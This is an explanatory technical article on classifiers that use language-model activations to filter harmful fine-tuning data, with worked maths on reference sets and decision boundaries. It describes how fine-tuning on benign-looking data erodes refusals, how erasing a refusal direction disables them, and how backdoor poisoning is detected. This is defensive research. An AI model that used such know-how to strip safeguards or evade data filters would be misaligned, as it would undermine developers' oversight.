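# Representation-space classifiers for filtering harmful training data

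## Harmful training data and the internal representations of a language model

A representation-space classifier filters training data for language models. It runs each candidate text through a language model and compares the resulting internal activations with those of examples that people have labeled safe or harmful. Developers then remove the texts classified as harmful before training. Research on these filters concentrates on fine-tuning, where a fairly small amount of data can undo a model's safety training.

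### Fine-tuning and fine-tuning services

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and acquires most of its knowledge and fluency. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. One round of fine-tuning is for safety. *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation* (Ham, Choi et al., 2025) describes an alignment stage that pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. Later rounds adapt the model to a task such as medical question answering or programming, and can make it less likely to refuse harmful prompts.

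A fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a model that they do not own. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of example conversations, picks a base model and starts a job. The file needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. The provider has not seen this data before. In their threat model, Ham and colleagues assume that some percentage of the upload is harmful and that the customer does not mark which part. They also assume that the provider knew nothing about the data's distribution when it aligned the model.

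OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. It closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and the remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft announced that its Foundry platform would continue fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after OpenAI stopped, for customers who joined by the end of March 2026. Harmful training data remains a problem whichever vendors offer fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on data from elsewhere is in the same position as a provider. The experiments on filtering mostly use open-weight models.

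Providers already screen what customers upload, and they can reject harmless data by mistake. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a training file as unsafe, though the customer describes it as clean and compliant. Nobody else can inspect the file to check, but the complaint illustrates how a false alarm could prevent a customer from fine-tuning a model on legitimate data.

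### Openly harmful and safety-degrading examples

An openly harmful example is one whose text a reader would recognise as harmful. For instance, an uploaded file might contain a question about how to get into a neighbour's locked house while the family is on holiday, and a cheerful reply with numbered steps. Training on pairs like this teaches the model to answer such requests.

A safety-degrading example looks harmless but weakens the model's refusals when the model is trained on it. It might be a request for ten party games for a seven-year-old, with a reply that opens with "Sure!" and lists all ten. Nobody could tell by reading the text whether it would do any damage.

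The term comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, who also measured how much ordinary data can damage a model's safety. They fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 examples drawn at random from Alpaca and from Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions, and averaged the results over three draws. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. It answered 18.5% after training on the Alpaca examples and 51% after training on the Dolly examples. Dolly at least tripled the rate of harmful answers for every model on all three safety tests used, whereas Alpaca made Llama 3 slightly safer on one of them.

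*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on why harmless text has this effect. It compares the activations of Llama 3 8B on harmful requests before and after harmless fine-tuning. The activations moved considerably towards compliance along a direction that separates compliant from refusing responses, but hardly moved along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained visibly separate in a two-dimensional plot of the fine-tuned model's activations. These results suggest that the fine-tuned model still represents harmful requests as harmful but is more likely to comply with them. The analysis covers only one model, and a plot is weak evidence of separation, but the explanation fits the party-games example, in which training on many compliant answers makes the model more compliant.

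It also explains what a guard model can miss. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe using a fixed list of harm categories. The break-in request falls under a category for crime, and a competent guard model will flag it. The party games fall under no category, so "safe" is the correct label. They are harmful because of how training on them changes another model's weights, which no list of forbidden topics covers. Li and colleagues name Llama Guard, MD-Judge and OpenAI's moderation service as filters with this gap. Representations at least offer different evidence, since they can come from the model that will learn from the data.

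### From a text to a single vector

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, first cuts a text into tokens and assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer two components add something to every vector: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ as $x_i^{(l)}$ and the two steps as

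$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into probabilities for the next token. A researcher with access to the model can save the vectors at any point before this conversion. Each vector is a representation of the text at a given layer and token position, also called a hidden state or embedding.

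A language model produces too many internal vectors per training example for direct comparison. A model with 32 layers produces 6,400 vectors for an example of 200 tokens, and each vector holds thousands of numbers. A filter needs one vector per example, so its designer has to choose a layer and then a way to reduce that layer's token vectors to one, called pooling.

The most common choice is the last token. The subscript $1{:}i$ in the first equation stops at $i$ because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's vector can draw on the entire text. Papers differ on which token they treat as last. Li and colleagues use the marker that closes the whole example, after the response. Ham and colleagues use the end of the prompt, before the response, so a harmful request gets the same vector whether the response refuses or gives step-by-step help.

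The alternative is to average over tokens. Zhang and colleagues average over the response tokens when they compute their compliance direction, but they use the last response token when they choose the layer. An average weights all tokens equally, so a single bad sentence in a long answer will shift it only slightly.

### How researchers measure a filter

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
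| Cosine similarity | The dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths; 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions | (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96 |
| AUROC | The probability that a filter scores a random harmful example above a random safe one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | With harmful scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and safe scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful score is higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 |
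| Precision | The share of removed examples that are in fact harmful | 80 harmful examples among 100 removed: 0.8 |
| Recall | The share of all harmful examples that the filter removes | 80 removed out of 200 harmful: 0.4 |
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing | 30 answers to 200 requests: 15% |

Precision falls as harmful examples become rarer, while AUROC stays the same. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 uploaded examples are harmful, and that a filter removes 9 of them along with 1% of the safe examples. Its recall is 0.9, but its precision is only about 0.08 because it also removes about 100 safe examples. A filter can therefore score well on a test set with equal numbers of safe and harmful examples even when most of what it removes in use is safe.

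Attack success rate describes the model after training. It depends on how the answers are judged (Li and colleagues use Llama Guard 3) and on how the testers set up the model. Arditi and colleagues tested a Llama 2 7B model after editing its weights to disable refusals. The rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and 79.9% without it. Rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, so a difference between two models within one experiment is more informative.

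### History

Activation-based filtering began as a defence against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants training examples that carry a small mark and a wrong label, so that the trained network misbehaves only when the mark appears. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the contaminated data, collected the activations of its last hidden layer, and used them to split the examples of each label into two clusters. With 10% of a set of handwritten digits poisoned, this separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, against 58.6% when clustering raw pixels. The method also worked on film reviews. In the same month, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, scored each image by its squared distance from the class average along the direction in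 which the activations varied most, removed the images with the highest scores, and retrained the network. They too found no usable separation in raw pixels. They also proved that the separation is reliable if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, so the guarantee requires a larger distance when poison is rarer. In one attack where the network had only partly learned the backdoor, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the removal. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle marks, such as a single altered pixel, can leave the two groups poorly separated. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) later applied Tran and colleagues' method to models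 of program code. Neither of the 2018 methods needs examples already known to be clean or poisoned, because both look for a second population inside the contaminated data.

These classifiers also draw on research into why chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. When they erased this direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests; when they added it, the model refused harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Ham and colleagues then used the same direction to detect harmful training prompts. Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025, in which Wollschläger and colleagues found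 families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals based on a lack of ability. The direction a filter uses therefore depends on the examples used to compute it.

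### The basic procedure

Filters for language models follow the same steps. The developer collects a set of safe examples and a set of harmful ones, often no more than a hundred or so of each, and runs them through a model to get one representation per example at a chosen layer. The developer then uses these representations to compute a boundary between the two classes. A simple version uses only the class mean (the average representation) of each set, and scores a new example by its cosine similarity to the harmful mean minus its cosine similarity to the safe mean. The developer scores all the new data, removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. How well this works depends on separability, the degree to which safe and harmful examples occupy different regions of the space, and on whether the removed examples are the ones that would have changed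 the model's behaviour. The developer can check this second condition only by measuring the attack success rate after training.

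## Reference sets and what they teach the filter

A filter learns what counts as harmful only from its reference sets, the small collections of examples that people have already labeled safe or harmful. The boundary it learns between the sets reflects every systematic difference between them. If the harmful examples are longer than the safe ones or come from a different source, the filter will partly sort new data by length or source.

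A simplified model shows why. Suppose that the representation of example $i$ is a sum of contributions from its attributes:

$$r_i = b + h_i\,u_{\text{harm}} + \ell_i\,u_{\text{length}} + q_i\,u_{\text{phrasing}} + e_i$$

Here $b$ is common to all texts, each $u$ is a direction in the space, the numbers $h_i$, $\ell_i$ and $q_i$ give the amount of each attribute in the example, and $e_i$ is random variation. Subtracting the safe mean (S) from the harmful mean (H) gives

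$$\bar r_H - \bar r_S = (\bar h_H - \bar h_S)\,u_{\text{harm}} + (\bar\ell_H - \bar\ell_S)\,u_{\text{length}} + (\bar q_H - \bar q_S)\,u_{\text{phrasing}} + (\bar e_H - \bar e_S).$$

An attribute drops out only if its average is the same in both sets. The last term is due to chance and shrinks as the sets grow, but the other terms don't, so collecting fifty times as many examples from the same two sources only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Real representations are not exactly additive, but the same problem affects any method that looks for differences between the two sets. The designer therefore has to decide which attributes to hold equal, and published filters make different choices.

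### Harmful requests against harmless requests

A common design compares harmful requests with harmless ones. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, a revised version of their paper on filtering with the refusal direction, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) compute a refusal direction from 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled harmful or harmless, and the harmless prompts come from Alpaca. Their filter scores each uploaded example by the cosine similarity between its prompt vector and the refusal direction, without using the response, and drops the example if the score exceeds a threshold.

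The two collections differ in authorship, topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness. Ham and colleagues probably strengthen these other differences when they train the model that supplies the representations. They add a term to its training objective that pushes the cosine similarity towards 1 for the harmful prompts and towards −1 for the harmless ones, and any cue that distinguishes BeaverTails from Alpaca helps to achieve this. Their tests can't show how much such cues matter, because the harmful prompts in the test uploads come from another part of BeaverTails, while the harmless ones come from other datasets, such as school mathematics problems. A filter that recognised the style of BeaverTails would do as well as one that recognised harm.

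Research on the refusal direction has the same weakness. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the method of Arditi and colleagues, with 128 harmful prompts from four safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. It then chooses the candidate direction whose removal leaves the fewest refusals of harmful prompts, provided that adding it causes some refusals of harmless prompts and that removing it barely changes the model's output on harmless prompts. This test eliminates a direction that encodes only phrasing, because removing that direction would not stop the refusals. A direction that mixes refusal with phrasing could still pass, and the phrasing would then affect the score of every example in an upload.

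*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) offers a partial remedy for classifiers that predict refusal from activations. It pairs each request that a model should refuse with a harmless one, and uses another language model to rewrite each in the style of the other. Adding the rewritten prompts makes the two sets more similar in phrasing, but they still differ in topic, because rewording a question about explosives doesn't change its subject.

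### Answered requests against refused requests

Li and colleagues use the same 100 requests in both reference sets. They take five harmful requests from each of 20 categories in an existing safety dataset, and pair each request once with a harmful answer from an uncensored model and once with a refusal. The topics and phrasing of the requests therefore largely cancel out. The filter takes its vector after the response, so the boundary reflects the difference between answering and refusing.

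It also reflects whatever usually accompanies that difference. Refusals tend to be short, while answers to how-to questions tend to be long and are often lists. Among the 1,000 Alpaca examples that this filter scored as most harmful to Llama 3.1, 872 had point-by-point responses, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. The responses averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 overall. The 1,000 lowest-scoring examples included only 5 point-by-point responses and averaged 48 tokens.

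Li and colleagues suggest that long lists disrupt a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests briefly. But long lists may score high simply because the harmful answers in the reference sets are long and the refusals are short, whatever the lists' effect on safety. Both explanations could be true, since training on the high-scoring examples does weaken refusals, and length may be part of the reason. Repeating the ranking with long refusals and short harmful answers would help separate the two.

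Neither set contains ordinary helpful answers to harmless questions, which make up most of a typical upload. The party-games example from the previous section resembles the harmful answers more than the refusals partly because it contains an answer rather than a refusal. The score is therefore more useful for ranking the examples in an upload than for labeling any one of them harmful. Li and colleagues use it to rank examples in their tests on programming, medical and mathematical data, where they remove the 2,000 highest-scoring examples out of 10,000.

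Comparing requests and comparing responses probably capture different properties of the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computes a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, much as Ham and colleagues compute what they call the refusal feature. It distinguishes this from a refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. In a specially constructed prompting task, the two directions had opposite effects. These experiments change a model's behaviour rather than filter its training data, so they support the distinction only indirectly.

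### Harmful examples alone, or no reference sets

A developer could also collect only harmful examples and remove whatever resembles them. Li and colleagues tested this by dropping the similarity to refusals from their score. The ranking became worse at both ends. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples did less damage to a model, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring did more. The additive model suggests that this happened because similarity to the harmful mean includes everything the harmful examples share with all other text, such as the chat format and the language ($b$ in the equation). Subtracting the similarity to a second set removes most of this common part, so the score depends more on the difference between the sets.

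Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use no reference sets to find their direction. Their method, SAFT, uses the same kind of score as Tran and colleagues' backdoor defence, but computes it over the entire upload instead of one class at a time. With $z_i$ for the representation of example $i$ minus the upload's average, and $v_1$ for the direction of greatest variation, the simplest version of the score is

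$$s_i = \langle z_i, v_1\rangle^2$$

They use 100 labeled examples from BeaverTails to choose the threshold and the number of directions.

The method assumes that harm is the main way in which the uploaded examples differ from one another. An upload that is half English and half French might vary most by language, and the filter would then score examples by language. It also assumes that harmful examples are a minority, because squaring removes the sign and leaves the score with no harmful or safe side. Suppose that the harmful and safe means lie a distance $\Delta$ apart along $v_1$, and that a share $\lambda$ of the upload is harmful. The overall average then lies $(1-\lambda)\Delta$ from the harmful mean and $\lambda\Delta$ from the safe mean, so the ratio of the squared distances is

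$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\right)^2.$$

This ratio is 81 when 10% of the data is harmful, about 5.4 at 30%, and 1 at 50%, where the two means get the same score. Above 50%, a typical safe example scores higher than a typical harmful one.

When harmful examples are very rare, some other difference, such as topic, is more likely to determine $v_1$. This is because the difference between the means contributes $\lambda(1-\lambda)\Delta^2$ to the variance of the upload, which falls from $0.09\Delta^2$ when 10% of the examples are harmful to about $0.01\Delta^2$ when 1% are. Choi and colleagues tested harmful shares from 10% to 30%, which avoid both extremes, but even at 30% the best AUROC they report across different numbers of directions is only 0.69.

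### Four hard examples

The four training examples in the table show how comparing requests differs in practice from comparing responses. The table's entries are deductions from how each filter computes its score, not experimental results.

| Training example | What the developer would want | Harmful against harmless requests | Answered against refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get into a neighbour's locked house, answered with numbered steps | Remove | Removes | Removes |
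| The same question, refused | Keep | Removes | Keeps |
| Ten party games for a seven-year-old, answered with a long list | Remove if training on it weakens refusals | Keeps | Probably removes |
| How to kill time at an airport, refused | Remove | Probably keeps | Probably keeps |

A filter that compares requests gives both versions of the break-in question the same score, so it discards refusals that would have taught the model to be safe. It keeps the party games because that request is harmless. Ham and colleagues make up for the lost refusals by training the model on refusals from their own alignment data alongside the filtered upload.

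A filter that compares answers with refusals handles the first three examples better, but it is unlikely to remove the needless refusal, which resembles its safe set. Training on many such examples could make a model refuse ordinary requests. The attack success rate would not reveal this problem, because a model that refused everything would score 0%. A filter that compares requests would also keep the needless refusal, unless the alarming verb raised the airport question's score above the threshold.

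If we set aside the party games, the developer wants to remove answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, while keeping refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. If a representation adds one contribution for a harmful request and another for an answer, no single straight boundary can separate the two groups, because the examples to remove are at opposite corners of a rectangle. The developer would need a curved boundary, two filters, or a model that also represents whether a response suits its request.

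### Size and coverage

The reference sets in these filters range from 100 to 5,000 examples each. Under the additive model, the chance error in the difference between the means has a variance of $\sigma^2(1/n_H + 1/n_S)$ in each dimension, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within each set and $n_H$ and $n_S$ are the set sizes. The typical error is therefore about seven times as large with 100 examples per set as with 5,000. This error matters less when the means are far apart, and a small, well-matched pair of sets may give a better boundary than a large, poorly matched one.

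Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study much smaller sets. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. One of the probes uses the difference between the cosine similarities to two class means, as Li and colleagues do. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. For the five best probes, this raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, but the gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives.

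The variance formula gives a similar pattern for class means. With 5 positives and 5 negatives the variance is $0.4\sigma^2$, and raising the negatives to 1,750 halves it. With 100 of each it is only $0.02\sigma^2$, so there is little left to gain. But the extra negatives came from the same emails as the test data. On a separate set of text messages, probes trained with 1 to 10 positives gained only 0.012 in AUROC from the extra negatives, and they caught slightly fewer spam messages when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

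Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the set this way helped the best probes about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Expanding it ten- or twentyfold reduced performance, and they suggest that the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated text. This is the same problem as a mismatch between BeaverTails and Alpaca, because the synthetic examples differ from the negatives in who wrote them as well as in being spam. Detecting spam or honesty is a different task from finding harmful training data, and Tyagi and Heimersheim describe spam as a relatively simple concept for current models.

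Which kinds of safe data the references cover may matter more than how many there are, although the clearest evidence comes from images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, clean image datasets that an attacker has poisoned with small, almost invisible changes, leaving the labels correct. Their default reference set has 22 images: two verified clean images from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate dataset supplies the training for the network that produces the representations. The method gives each candidate image $i$ an estimated probability of being poisoned,

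$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))},$$

where $j$ runs over the reference images, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar references dominate. It removes images that score 0.5 or more. Against three attacks on one standard dataset, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average.

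Han and colleagues then drew the clean references at random instead of balancing them across classes. The number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 180–220 to about 1,500–2,200, and the method needed about five confirmed poisons instead of two to find a comparable share of the rest. A random draw of 20 images from ten equally common classes misses 1.2 classes on average, and clean images from a missing class have no close clean reference to lower their score. A text filter could likewise wrongly remove legitimate medical questions if its safe set contained none, but the image experiments can't show how often this would happen.

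For the harmful reference set, Li and colleagues chose 20 categories to cover most of the harms in the three benchmarks they test on. Some categories are near-duplicates, with three for illegal activity and two each for privacy violations and misinformation, so the list covers about 16 distinct topics. Because they chose the categories with the benchmarks in mind, their results are weaker evidence of how well the filter detects kinds of harm that the references omit.

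### Errors in the reference sets

Some reference examples will have the wrong label, and the damage depends on how the filter uses them. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the safe set consists of ordinary harmful examples, the safe mean moves that fraction of the way towards the harmful mean, and the difference between the means shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)(\bar r_H-\bar r_S)$ without changing direction. A 1% error rate would hardly affect a filter that uses this direction.

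Methods that rely on individual references can be more fragile. In Han and colleagues' formula, a poison mislabeled as clean counts as evidence that similar poisons are clean. If two confirmed poisons and three mislabeled ones are all equally similar to a candidate, the candidate scores at most 2/5 and stays in the training data. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test errors in the verified clean set. They cite earlier work on five other image defences that assume an entirely clean reference set. The performance of these defences collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and one did worse than a random baseline with a single poisoned image among 100. In the same work, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that alter an image but leave its label intact.

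Text reviewers have similar trouble with safety-degrading examples, because they look harmless. Li and colleagues blame this for the weak performance of SEAL, a rival method that trains a model to rank data using a safe set of more than 100,000 examples. They argue that a set this large inevitably contains examples that weaken refusals, but they did not test this by cleaning the set and rerunning SEAL. A result from Choi and colleagues weakly supports the explanation. A model trained only on data that BeaverTails labels harmless still gave harmful responses to 32% of test questions, slightly more than a model trained on data filtered by SAFT.

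These errors are not random, so they would tilt the boundary as well as bring the means closer together. If the safe set contains many long, compliant lists, the safe mean moves towards such lists and the filter becomes less likely to remove them. Using refusals as the safe set avoids this error, because a reviewer can see whether a response is a refusal.

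## From two reference sets to a boundary

Once a developer has representations for both reference sets, they need a rule for using them to classify each new example. Published filters use several rules, which can classify the same example differently because each is based on a different assumption about the shape of the two classes.

### The nearest class mean

The simplest rule labels an example harmful if its representation $r$ lies closer to the harmful mean $\bar r_H$ than to the safe mean $\bar r_S$:

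$$\lVert r-\bar r_H\rVert^2 < \lVert r-\bar r_S\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out both sides gives

$$\lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,r\cdot\bar r_H + \lVert\bar r_H\rVert^2 < \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,r\cdot\bar r_S + \lVert\bar r_S\rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert r\rVert^2$ cancels. With $d=\bar r_H-\bar r_S$ for the difference of the means and $m=\tfrac12(\bar r_H+\bar r_S)$ for the point halfway between them, the rest rearranges to

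$$d\cdot r > d\cdot m.$$

This condition is linear in $r$, so the boundary is flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in a language model's representation space, which has thousands of dimensions. It bisects the segment between the two means at a right angle.

Dividing $d\cdot r$ by the length of $d$ gives the projection of $r$ onto the difference of the means, which is how far the example lies along the line from safe to harmful. A filter that compares this projection with a threshold therefore also has a hyperplane perpendicular to $d$ as its boundary. The nearest-mean rule sets the threshold at the midpoint between the means. Raising the threshold moves the hyperplane towards the harmful mean without tilting it, so the filter removes fewer examples.

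The rule works best when both classes are round and equally spread. If the harmful examples form two clusters on opposite sides of the safe ones, the harmful mean falls among the safe examples and the rule can't separate the two classes.

### Cosine similarity

Filters for language models use cosine similarity more often than distance. Li and colleagues use the difference between an example's similarities to the two class means, and Ham and colleagues use its similarity to $d$. Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction from the origin, so using it instead of distance can change how an example is classified.

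Suppose that a representation has just two numbers, that the harmful mean is $(3,1)$ and the safe mean $(-1,1)$, and that the new example is at $(1,2)$. Its squared distance to each mean is 5, so it lies exactly on the nearest-mean boundary. Its cosine similarities are

$$\frac{3+2}{\sqrt{10}\sqrt5}\approx 0.71 \quad\text{(harmful)}, \qquad \frac{-1+2}{\sqrt2\sqrt5}\approx 0.32 \quad\text{(safe)}.$$

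The difference is +0.39, which counts as harmful if the threshold is zero. The two rules give opposite labels to some other points. An example at $(0.8,1)$ is closer to the safe mean (1.8 away, against 2.2 from the harmful mean), but its cosine difference is +0.73, so the cosine rule labels it harmful.

The reason is that the two boundaries pass through different places. When the cosine difference is zero, the length of $r$ drops out and the boundary is

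$$r\cdot\left(\frac{\bar r_H}{\lVert\bar r_H\rVert}-\frac{\bar r_S}{\lVert\bar r_S\rVert}\right)=0.$$

This is also a hyperplane, but it always passes through the origin, whereas the nearest-mean boundary passes through the midpoint of the means. The two coincide only if the means are equally long, and here their lengths are 3.16 and 1.41. Subtracting the midpoint $(1,1)$ from every vector first would remove the conflict. The new example would move to $(0,1)$, at a right angle to both shifted means, and the tie would return. The score that Li and colleagues define doesn't subtract the midpoint, so it depends partly on where the origin lies relative to the two classes.

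A nonzero threshold also bends the boundary. The points $r$ whose cosine with $d$ exceeds $\tau$ form a cone around $d$ with its tip at the origin. Ham and colleagues set $\tau=0.9$ in the first version of their paper, so their filter removes prompts within about 26 degrees of the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, $d$ is $(4,0)$ and the point $(1,2)$ lies 63 degrees from it. Their cosine is 0.45, so a threshold of 0 would remove the point but a threshold of 0.9 would keep it.

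### Trained classifiers

Class means summarise each reference set in one vector and discard how the examples vary around it. A logistic probe keeps this information. It estimates the probability that an example is harmful as

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot r+b)}},$$

where training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The boundary at 50% is the hyperplane $w\cdot r+b=0$. It is flat like the nearest-mean boundary, but $w$ need not point along the difference of the means. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together, the ideal weights are

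$$w=\Sigma^{-1}d.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example both coordinates have a standard deviation of 2 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. The ideal $w$ then points along $(1,-0.8)$ instead of $(1,0)$. If the classes are equally common, the new example at $(1,2)$ gets a 10% probability of being harmful. Its second coordinate is above average, and because of the correlation, the first coordinate of such an example tends to be above the average for its class too. Here the first coordinate is above the safe average but below the harmful average of 3.

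A linear probe can easily fit the reference examples too closely. Llama 3 8B produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, and in that many dimensions a hyperplane can separate any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. A probe trained on a few hundred examples can therefore classify them perfectly even if the labels are random, so its accuracy should be measured on examples that weren't used to train it.

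*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trains logistic probes on 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. It takes the usual precautions of penalizing large weights and testing each probe on the fifth of the prompts left out of its training, rotating which fifth is left out. Accuracy was about 99.7%, or roughly two mistakes in 600, at early, middle and final layers of Llama 3 8B and two fine-tuned variants. But the harmful and harmless prompts again come from different collections, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may rely on differences in source, topic or phrasing.

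Other trained classifiers draw the boundary differently. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines detectors of malicious prompts that use a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Unlike a class mean, which every example affects, this boundary is unaffected by examples far from it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains a small neural network on the last-token vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. Such a network can learn a curved boundary, which could in principle correctly classify the four combinations of request and response where a single hyperplane can fail. But it would need labeled examples of all four, and the paper uses only prompts.

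### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour rule finds the $k$ reference examples most similar to the new one and takes a majority vote of their labels, without computing a mean or weights. The image filter SAGE, described in the previous section, uses a version in which every reference example votes and the most similar ones count most.

The rule matters when a class consists of several clusters. Suppose the harmful references in the two-dimensional example are at $(1,3)$ and $(5,-1)$, and the safe ones are at $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,2)$. The class means are still $(3,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, though no harmful reference is near $(3,1)$. The new example at $(1,2)$ is at distance 1 from a harmful reference and 2 from the nearest safe one, so nearest-neighbour classification labels it harmful.

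Harmful text may well form several clusters, because malware and harassment have little in common apart from being harmful. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains a separate logistic probe for each of 55 categories of harm, using 10 prompts per category and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca, and reports high accuracy across layers and categories. The resulting 55 directions are weak evidence of 55 clusters, because probes trained on such small samples would point in different directions even if the categories were identical.

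The table collects the verdicts on the example at $(1,2)$.

| Rule | Assumption about the classes | Verdict on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | Both are round and equally spread | Tie |
| Difference of cosines, threshold 0 | Each lies in its own range of directions from the origin, and length is irrelevant | Harmful (+0.39) |
| Cosine with the difference of means, threshold 0.9 | Harmful examples lie in a narrow cone around that difference | Safe (0.45) |
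| Logistic probe, with the correlation of 0.8 | A flat boundary at some angle separates them | Safe (10% probability of harm) |
| Single nearest neighbour, with the four references above | Examples close together share a label | Harmful |

### How separation determines the error rate

The distance between the class means says little until one compares it with the spread of the examples around them. Suppose that both classes are spherical Gaussians, with the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction and means a distance $D$ apart. Projected onto the line between the means, the safe examples have scores centred on 0 and the harmful ones have scores centred on $D$, both with standard deviation $s$. The nearest-mean rule puts the threshold at $D/2$. It misses a harmful example if the score falls more than $D/2$ below its average, and it removes a safe one if the score rises more than $D/2$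 above. Both errors have the same probability,

$$\text{error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The AUROC follows from the difference between the scores of one random harmful and one random safe example. This difference has mean $D$ and variance $2s^2$, so it is positive with probability

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

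| $D/s$ | Error at the midpoint | AUROC | Recall if 1% of safe examples may be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 95% |

Even a filter with an AUROC of 0.92 misses almost two thirds of the harmful examples if the developer will accept losing only 1% of the safe ones. Small differences in AUROC near 1 can therefore matter a lot.

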